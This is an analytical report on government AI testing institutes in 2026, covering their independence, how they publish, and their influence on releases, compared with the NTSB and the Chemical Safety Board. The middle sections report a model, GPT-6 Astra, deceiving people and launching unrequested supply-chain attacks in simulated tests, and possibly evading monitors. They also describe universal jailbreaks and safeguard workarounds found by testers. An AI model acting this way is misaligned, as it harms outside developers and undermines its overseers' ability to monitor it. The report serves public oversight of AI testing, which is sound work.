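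Legislators can hold hearings, provide money and change the law, but they can act only on what they know. On 4 August 2026 Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies judge a model's risk and who decides on restrictions. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so either he didn't know or he wanted the answer on record. The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They could read the annex but not quote it in a public debate. The day after their letter, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the Treasury secretary with similar concerns about unreleased models (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

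An institute abroad can repeat a test and warn its own government. The British and American institutes did this together for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

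Cooperation was probably easier because the main subject was a Chinese model. A confidentiality agreement or a request like Washington's in September 2026 can stop institutes from sharing findings about an unreleased American model. The international network of institutes helps mostly by agreeing on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces shared practices for automated tests, which help institutes compare results but don't provide warnings about particular models.

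### The public, and the case for secrecy

Publication matters more to an institute that can't enforce anything than to a regulator that can stop a launch. The regulator can work in private because the company must obey whether or not anyone else knows. A developer that ignores an advisory institute's private finding loses little except goodwill. If the finding is public, customers can delay buying the model, journalists can ask what the company did about the problem, and legislators can ask why nobody was required to fix it.

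The prospect of a published report on launch day can be enough to get a developer to fix a problem beforehand. The developer loses that reason to act if reports are never published.

Publication also lets outsiders check the institute's findings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the chips, settings and model version used, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work.

Some secrecy is still sensible. If testers publish how they got around a safeguard, criminals can use the same method until the developer fixes it. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers may train models on them, even by accident. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored about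 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%. CAISI published the scores and kept the questions private, which seems the right compromise.

A broader security argument is that individually harmless facts can be harmful when combined. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed all its public reports from its website in 2026, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American military weaknesses from the reports. Critics suspected that the Pentagon was trying to avoid oversight, partly because the defence secretary had already ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, but readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. A legal duty to publish therefore doesn't guarantee publication,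 but it gives legislators a specific breach to complain about.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI models than for weapons, because an aircraft can keep a design flaw for decades, whereas developers replace their models within months. It also justifies hiding details more than conclusions. A statement that a model launched with an unrepaired weakness in its cyber safeguards is of little use to an attacker but very useful to an electricity company deciding whether to connect that model to its network. An unreleased model with alarming abilities is a harder case, because even announcing that it exists could attract thieves.

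The administration has kept the rules secret as well as the results. It declined to release key documents on its testing framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What UK AISI publishes, and when

UK AISI publishes a good deal, but on no obvious schedule. It issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report in 2025, but apparently did not publish some other results from that year until July 2026, when it compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models and cited "internal testing conducted in 2025". Outsiders therefore waited at least six months for those results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute calling the comparison its "first public analysis" of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this field.

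Publication in 2026 was sometimes much faster:

- The British government cited the institute's results on Mythos a week after Anthropic announced the model.
- The joint results on Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model's release and four days before the planned publication of its weights, so people could read the warning before they could download the model.
- Results on GLM-5.2 took about a month.
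- Some results on GPT-6 Astra came out on 1 December, nearly three months after its release.

A week is soon enough to warn most businesses. After three months, many customers will already have connected the model to their systems.

It is harder to establish what UK AISI withholds. The institute doesn't seem to publish a full list of the models it has tested or its rules on what developers may see beforehand. If there is no report on a model, the institute may not have tested it, may have found nothing, or may have found something it won't publish. It was at least willing to publish a report on its own incident of July 2026, even though doing so was embarrassing.

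### The US centre in 2026

The American centre lost two directors in four months and came under closer White House control. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* covers much of this. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June, describes the halt to publication. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, gave more details in a letter to the commerce secretary, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information.

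| 2026 | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he becomes director | AP and Khanna. Unnamed officials link the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic |
| May | The centre's announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappears from its website | Transformer. Unnamed sources say the White House ordered this |
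| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implements the executive order | Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months | AP and Khanna, who also cites press reports that the White House forced him out |
| October | The administration plans to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House | An unnamed White House official, through CNA |
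| By November | Staff receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials in AP |

The centre's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after the June instruction, so AP's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July, so it probably came out after its cover date. On 24 November the centre also asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

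But the two assessments were of Chinese models and included American models only for comparison. There seems to have been no assessment since June that focused on an American model. CAISI's best-known reports from 2025 were also about Chinese models, so the instruction may have changed less than AP's wording implies.

Congress had also begun asking questions before August, the date AP gives. On 30 June Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. Khanna's letter of 13 August was narrower and dealt mainly with the missing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre in its own AI Action Plan to study these and publish "as appropriate", but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on them. Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September, but none appears to be public.

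Critics see the closer ties to the White House as political interference. They worry that officials could soften a finding to please the AI industry before anyone outside reads it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the national-security framing favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If the reported motive is right, the removal of Burns is the best evidence for the critics' view of political interference, because four days was too short for anyone to judge his work.

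Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The export order in June supports that argument, since the centre was far from that decision and its tests had little influence on it. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials the three would report to, had also told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

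Both readings could be right, since the White House may listen more to the centre's staff while fewer people outside learn what they found. That arrangement works only while the White House wants to act. Restrictions that clearly followed the centre's own tests would be evidence of influence, and a leak or accident that revealed a serious finding officials had held back would be evidence of interference.

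### Four tests of independence

An institute can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions.

| Question | US centre | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints its leaders? | The administration, which removed one director after four days | The government; no act of Parliament protects the director's post |
| Who funds it? | Congress, with $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years | The Treasury, with £66 million a year and another £120 million promised |
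| Who can suppress a report? | White House officials, who reportedly stopped publication in June 2026 | Ministers could, but no case is publicly known |
| Who chooses what it tests? | Developers, for unreleased closed models; the centre, for open-weight models, with instructions to study Chinese ones | Developers, for unreleased closed models; the institute, for open-weight models |

The US centre is slightly less dependent on the executive for funding, because Congress can give it money that the White House didn't ask for, whereas Britain's Parliament approves spending that the government proposes. UK AISI has the better record on publication, but that depends on ministers choosing not to interfere, and a future prime minister could change this without a new law.

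Neither institute chooses which unreleased models to test independently of developers. There are therefore two possible explanations for why OpenAI urged the administration in June 2026 to preserve the US centre's power and give it more resources. The company may value the centre's technical skill, which outsiders also praise. It may also prefer testers who can't delay a launch to security officials who might.

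## What testing has changed in models and releases

Testers who can't delay a launch may still improve what the company launches. Showing that they have requires a finding by the institute, a later change by the developer, and some reason to think the developer would not have made the change anyway. The last is the hardest to establish because developers run their own tests and hire private testers who look for the same problems.

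Most of the evidence about what testing has changed comes from developers, because usually only the developer knows whether its own staff had already found a problem. A company that wants testing to stay voluntary has a reason to show that voluntary testing works, and an institute has a budget to justify. Their claims are more convincing when an outsider can check them or when they embarrass whoever makes them.

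### Repairs that developers credit to the institutes

The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI's staff first thought the product's other defences made the weaknesses harmless. They then combined the weaknesses with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day and that CAISI had to innovate to find it.

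If that is right, OpenAI's own staff would probably not have found the weaknesses soon, so this is fairly good evidence that the testers influenced the product, although it relies on OpenAI's own account. Circumstances also favoured the testers, because the danger was obvious, the repair was quick, and the product was already on sale, so OpenAI didn't have to move a launch date.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI staff attacked successive versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI's engineers strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get around a model's safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests instead of just one.

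They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. According to OpenAI, some led to product fixes, others to changes in how it enforced its rules, and others to further training of its classifiers. The company doesn't say how many led to no change. It reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would probably have triggered enough alerts to get banned.

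Other testers might have found some of the same weaknesses, since OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three separate campaigns. But UK AISI had the unusual advantages of being able to read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and of testing with the system that bans suspicious accounts switched off. These advantages make it more likely that the institute found weaknesses others would have missed. They also mean that real attackers would have struggled to find some of those weaknesses, so a repair can be entirely due to the institute and still prevent little harm.

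Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. It describes weaknesses that government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers before and after launch. Some needed only a patch, but one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that single attack would have left similar ones open.

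The redesign is probably the strongest evidence of influence in either account. Anthropic had an option that required less work, and it explicitly says it chose the redesign because of what the testers discovered. It doesn't report postponing a launch for it.

Both governments publicised these results. NIST wrote of "concrete security improvements" and UK AISI welcomed the two accounts, but both directed readers to the companies' websites for the details. Their statements show that the institutes didn't dispute the companies' versions, which is useful but is not independent confirmation.

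The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested. The increase is good evidence that safeguards improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's work and how much from the developers' own efforts.

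The record for 2026, including the system cards that credit UK AISI with finding weaknesses, contains more findings than fixes with dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two sections on UK AISI's tests of how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, but neither lists a change that OpenAI made in response.

### Four decisions about releases

Four decisions in 2026 kept a powerful model, or some of its abilities, from customers. They are a harder test of influence than repairs because each could cost the developer sales.

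Anthropic decided in April not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, although no law required this. Gizmodo reports that the company feared what malicious users could do with a model so good at finding security gaps. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend networks or run critical infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

According to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, UK AISI judged Claude Mythos "a step up" from earlier models. The institute published that assessment after Anthropic had announced the restriction. Its staff had early access and may have warned Anthropic privately, but there appears to be no public evidence that they did, or that a warning affected the decision.

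OpenAI made the second decision when it limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against harmful cyber use and trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk.

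Most of the evidence OpenAI has described for Astra's cyber ability comes from the company itself. In one internal test on recently disclosed software flaws, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. The Hugging Face hack in July had also pushed the company towards stricter internal controls. Federal officials also reviewed Astra before launch, but that review is secret, so it is impossible to tell whether they asked for any of the limits.

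The third decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes this to the kind of unauthorised attack that UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but cites no source. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI's internal tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

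The Wall Street Journal's story and UK AISI's post about the older GPT-6 Astra both appeared on 28 September, which may explain why the Italian article connected them. UK AISI's work could have made OpenAI's staff look harder for this behaviour in the next model, but nobody has documented that influence.

In the fourth decision, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to take Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after it went on sale. It stayed off the market for about 18 days. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government and UK AISI had both tested the model before launch and neither had found a universal jailbreak.

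The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) denies that the method exposed those abilities. Anthropic's staff found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model they tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

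Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong, its tests are an odd basis for a ban, which fits Transformer's conclusion that the tests had little influence on the order. CAISI may have helped end the suspension by checking the new safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't say how much weight officials gave to CAISI's view.

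The new classifier is better evidence for the effect of compulsion than of advice. Anthropic considered the problem minor but still fixed it in under three weeks, even though the fix had some downsides for customers. Without the order, it might have fixed the problem later or not at all. Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, technical staff to help with testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

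| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | On what power | Known part of an institute's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Its control over its own product | None |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June | Commerce Department; Anthropic then disabled the model for everyone | Export controls | Little in the order; CAISI checked the repair |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September | OpenAI | Its own safety policy | None |
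| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Its control over its own product | None |

There may have been a fifth case. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a "government-mandated preview" of GPT-5.6 before its wider release in July. "Mandated" may be too strong, because the article cites no legal power for the preview and the June executive order provides only for voluntary reviews. If officials did require it, this would be another case of government authority affecting a release with no documented role for an institute's test.

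### The unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its launch show more clearly what happens when an institute has a worrying result and no power to act on it. The institute tested whether the model would repeat something earlier models had done to real software projects. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks, told the model that previous attempts had failed, and made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the task, so no attack could reach a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

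Some runs ended in an unrequested supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers, and in some runs it first made useful contributions to win their trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

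UK AISI published these figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI had an early version of the finding by launch day. Its system card of 3 September reported that Astra had behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 after the testers rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI presumably knew some time before launch, since it had to write the card.

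Customers could also have read about the result in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which was out by 8 September. It is unclear why the rate later rose from 12% to 29.2%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, and probably changed the scenarios or how it counted. The increase doesn't show that the model got worse after launch.

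However, the September card gave no result for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so readers could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders but not that it did so more than four times as often as its predecessor, Sol. UK AISI may not have finished that comparison by then. Elsewhere in its launch material, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

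Both claims can be true because OpenAI and UK AISI tested the models in different situations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with Sol. UK AISI gave the models a frustrating hacking task with an apparent way out, which is a much rarer situation. OpenAI's test is closer to ordinary office use, while UK AISI's is closer to the work of an AI agent that a company uses to probe its defences. Such a company would want to know about the supply-chain attacks before buying the model.

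The result has another limit besides the small number of runs behind each percentage. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The finding would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt. UK AISI couldn't rule this out, but pointed to earlier incidents in which models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of the real world were fake.

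Astra also asked for permission in 81% of runs in the first set of results, which the older models never did, according to Help Net Security. An automated reply told it to use its own judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. One practical lesson is that customers should state the limits of a task explicitly and have a person answer such requests.

It is unknown whether the finding changed anything at OpenAI. The company extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which could catch this behaviour, but it attributes that system to its experience of using Astra internally, and it had begun tightening controls after the Hugging Face hack. On 29 September, the day after UK AISI's post, OpenAI added a section to the card on "dots", which are continuously running agents powered by Astra. OpenAI evidently didn't see the result as a reason to stop building products on the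 model, although its usual safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

### Releases that went ahead despite a concern

There appears to be no public case in which an institute warned a developer before a launch, asked it to wait, and was overruled. Three releases come close, but each lacks the request to wait.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June although, according to its launch announcement, UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". With more time, the institute might have completed the jailbreak or found that its approach did not work. Anthropic argued that nobody can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that it only needed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. That is a reasonable standard, but a longer test would have given a better idea of whether Fable 5 met it.

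Many AI companies let outsiders see only summaries of a model's reasoning. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber-attacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. The institute warned that if this continued after launch, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries, including the monitoring it planned for its own cyber evaluations. It also found that Astra could do more without writing down its reasoning and had greater control over what it wrote, both of which could help the model evade a monitor.

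OpenAI published all of this in the card on the day it released the model. UK AISI had run out of time to test how well people could monitor Astra in long tasks, and it made no overall judgement about monitoring. The private evaluator Apollo Research had only three days, and thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were weak evidence either way. OpenAI launched without waiting for anyone to fill these gaps. Anyone with paid access to Astra could check whether OpenAI has since fixed the missing summaries.

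The most recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

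OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks before UK AISI published its result on 1 December. OpenAI said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the institute had tested a pre-release version. It also said it had launched the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and required extra security checks for wider access. It isn't known whether UK AISI's result led to any of these measures or whether the institute gave OpenAI the result before launch.

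The result came too late to influence the launch, but it was useful to the people who might have to deal with the consequences. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their defences, take old systems offline and treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated. Its experts were careful not to overstate the danger. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated network had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended.

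### Why refusals are hard to find

Developers like to publicise the fixes they make after testing, but almost nobody has a reason to publicise a developer's refusal to make one. The developer would look careless, and an institute that complained in public might not get access to the next model. No known agreement requires anyone to record what the institute asked for.

Suppose an institute asks a developer for twelve repairs and three delays in a year. The developer makes ten of the repairs, refuses the other requests, and publishes a positive account of the ten. The public sees ten successes and no failures, although the institute got 83% of the repairs it wanted and none of the delays.

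Secrecy can also hide successes. A developer might postpone a launch because of an institute's warning and announce only that the model isn't ready. This seems less likely, because the company could gain credit for caution by explaining the delay. No known case shows that institutes can obtain a delay, but because one could go unreported, this is only weak evidence that they never do.

### Repairs and delays

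Companies have made repairs on the institutes' advice, especially repairs that did not delay a launch. The ChatGPT Agent fix took a day. Anthropic's redesign presumably took much longer, so a repair that loses few sales may still take a lot of engineers' time. Testers repeatedly attacked both companies' safeguards and retested them after repairs until they held up better, which looks more like indirect control than simply reporting a measurement.

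Developers sometimes delay releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. On the public record, these delays were the developers' own decisions, and the one developer that withdrew a model already on general sale did so under an order. An institute's advice may have contributed in some of these cases, but there is no documented case of a developer postponing a planned launch because an institute asked it to.

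The timing of tests may matter as much as developers' willingness to cooperate. A weakness found after launch can still lead to a repair, but testers who don't get the model before launch lose the chance to change its safeguards before customers use it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes about Mythos 5.1. The institutes could make their influence easier to judge, without revealing secrets about models, by each publishing once a year how many repairs and delays they requested from developers and how many of each they got.

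## How the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board get results without enforcement powers

For decades, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published a record of what it recommended, to whom, and what each recipient did. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, but it can't ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a design. *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB's guide for recipients, says the agency "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment".

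The NTSB is a recommendation-only agency, meaning it investigates and recommends but cannot order or punish. The smaller US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does similar work on chemical accidents. Both have persuaded companies and regulators to make many cheap changes but have had much more trouble with expensive ones. They also have legal advantages that the AI institutes lack.

### The NTSB's legal powers

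Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, then made it a separate agency in 1974. The department regulated transport, so its own rules and inspectors could contribute to an accident. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

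The president nominates the NTSB's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. When the board sends the White House a budget request or draft testimony, Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires it to send Congress a copy at the same time. No other agency may insist on approving the text first.

The NTSB has enforcement powers over evidence. It can subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the country and ask a federal court to punish anyone who refuses. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years. The board may also publish a trade secret to protect health and safety. It must first give the people concerned a chance to comment, but they have no veto like the one OpenAI had over METR's text.

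Investigators often don't need a subpoena, because companies help voluntarily through the party system. The NTSB invites organisations that know the equipment, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to become parties to the investigation. Their engineers collect facts in groups led by NTSB staff, and each party can submit its own conclusions. Company lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the board decides the probable cause without the parties.

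Letting companies take part in an investigation gives a small agency access to specialists it could never employ. But a company helping to investigate its own mistakes has an obvious interest in which facts receive attention. The investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 illustrates both the benefit and the risk. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, slightly injuring eight people. Two months later the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing hadn't named the employees who worked on such panels, and Boeing supplied the names the same day. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information as punishment for sharing unpublished details with reporters.

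In its final report, published in June 2025, the board found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft and that workers had opened the panel without making the required record. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and named weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, as a contributing cause.

Nobody can use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, since the board's conclusion about the cause can't become evidence against them. Federal regulations apply this bar only to the report containing the board's own determinations, so lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports.

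The secretary of transportation also has a legal duty to respond to the NTSB's recommendations, though not to accept them. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation, with a timetable for any part it adopts and reasons for any part it refuses. The NTSB puts each recommendation and reply in a free public database. For recommendations on airline operations, the secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain missed deadlines.

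This duty doesn't apply to companies. The NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, but they can ignore the request.

Even the Department of Transportation can refuse a recommendation indefinitely. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" so that operators couldn't use those labels to escape stricter rules. The FAA preferred to interpret the terms itself and eventually made clear that it would do nothing more. In 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. The FAA's reasons and the NTSB's objections are both on the public record.

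### What the 82% acceptance rate counts

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The NTSB counts a recommendation as accepted if the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or did something else that the board considers good enough. It counts a refusal or a failure to reply as unacceptable.

The rate leaves out open recommendations. The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations in all, so the rate would fall to about 68% if all the open ones eventually failed. This figure is rough because the board counts each recommendation once when issuing it but may count it once per recipient when closing it.

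Open recommendations matter most for government agencies, which can keep a dispute out of the acceptance rate for years by neither complying nor finally refusing. In 2025 the NTSB closed 43 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them (84%) as acceptable. But at the end of the year another 197 were open with replies the board considered unacceptable, including 62 at the road safety regulator, 60 at the FAA and 38 at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA).

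Even the annual totals are uncertain. The annual report gives 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures for all recipients in 2025, while the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives 67 and 9. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference, but about 90% of closures are acceptable in both counts.

A success may also be modest. After a freight train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county's emergency management agency to put the lessons into its plans. The agency can't give orders to the responding organisations, so its new plan only recommends that it pass any list of a train's cargo to the incident commanders at once. The NTSB counts this as full implementation, which is fair, because the agency did what the board asked. But the 82% acceptance rate doesn't measure how much the danger has been reduced.

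Some changes clearly made transport safer, and many of them came from companies with no duty to reply to the NTSB. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring after every repair or disassembly, and the NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026. The NTSB also recorded 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are changes that followed its work without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of a track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut the approach speed from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

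Such changes resemble the repairs that AI developers have made after testing. They cost little compared with another accident, which the recipient usually wants to prevent too. Recipients resist expensive changes more. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* attributes years of delay in aviation safety improvements to costs and competing priorities. On the railways, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

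### Fifty years to get automatic train braking

Positive train control is the best-known example of a long delay. The system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast.

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the NTSB recommended that the FRA study whether to require automatic train control. It repeated the advice after later accidents and put positive train control on its list of most wanted improvements in 1990. The FRA supported trials but did not require railways in general to install the system.

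On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. Congress was already working on rail safety bills, and 34 days after the collision President George W. Bush signed a law that required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain very toxic chemicals.

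The railways missed the deadline. In 2015, after they warned that they would have to stop some services, Congress extended it to the end of 2018, with two more years for those that met certain conditions. The railways finished in December 2020.

Cost explains much of the delay. When the FRA wrote the detailed rule, it estimated that the system would cost roughly twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. The NTSB doesn't have to weigh costs this way, so a regulator that rejects its advice isn't always negligent. Supporters of the system could answer that a single disaster with toxic chemicals might change that ratio.

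By the NTSB's count, positive train control could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed about 300 people between 1969 and 2020. The delay wasn't responsible for all those deaths, since the satellite navigation and digital radio that modern systems use weren't available in 1970. But in December 2017, two years after the original deadline for installing it, a passenger train took a curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, and three people died. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

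The NTSB had recommended positive train control for decades, so Congress had a worked-out solution when the Chatsworth collision prompted it to act. Without the NTSB's reports, legislators might have settled for banning phones in the driver's cab. But the railways installed the system because a law required it, and they took twelve years to finish after it passed.

The NTSB's largest recent case again led to quick action on a cheap change but a long wait for an expensive one. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to landing aircraft, and the agency reports that the transportation secretary acted immediately.

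The NTSB completed its full investigation a year after the collision and issued 50 recommendations. One is to require equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, which could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. In July 2026 the House and Senate still had competing bills on the subject. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) insisted that recipients must carry out all 50 to prevent another such collision.

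### The Chemical Safety Board and the dust explosions

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. The board didn't start work until 1998. It has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). That makes it comparable in size to the US centre.

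The CSB looks for the causes of an accident, while regulators mostly check whether a company broke a rule. When a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB traced the release to postponed maintenance, a lack of planning and poor communication between operators. A company can have all these problems without breaking a specific regulation.

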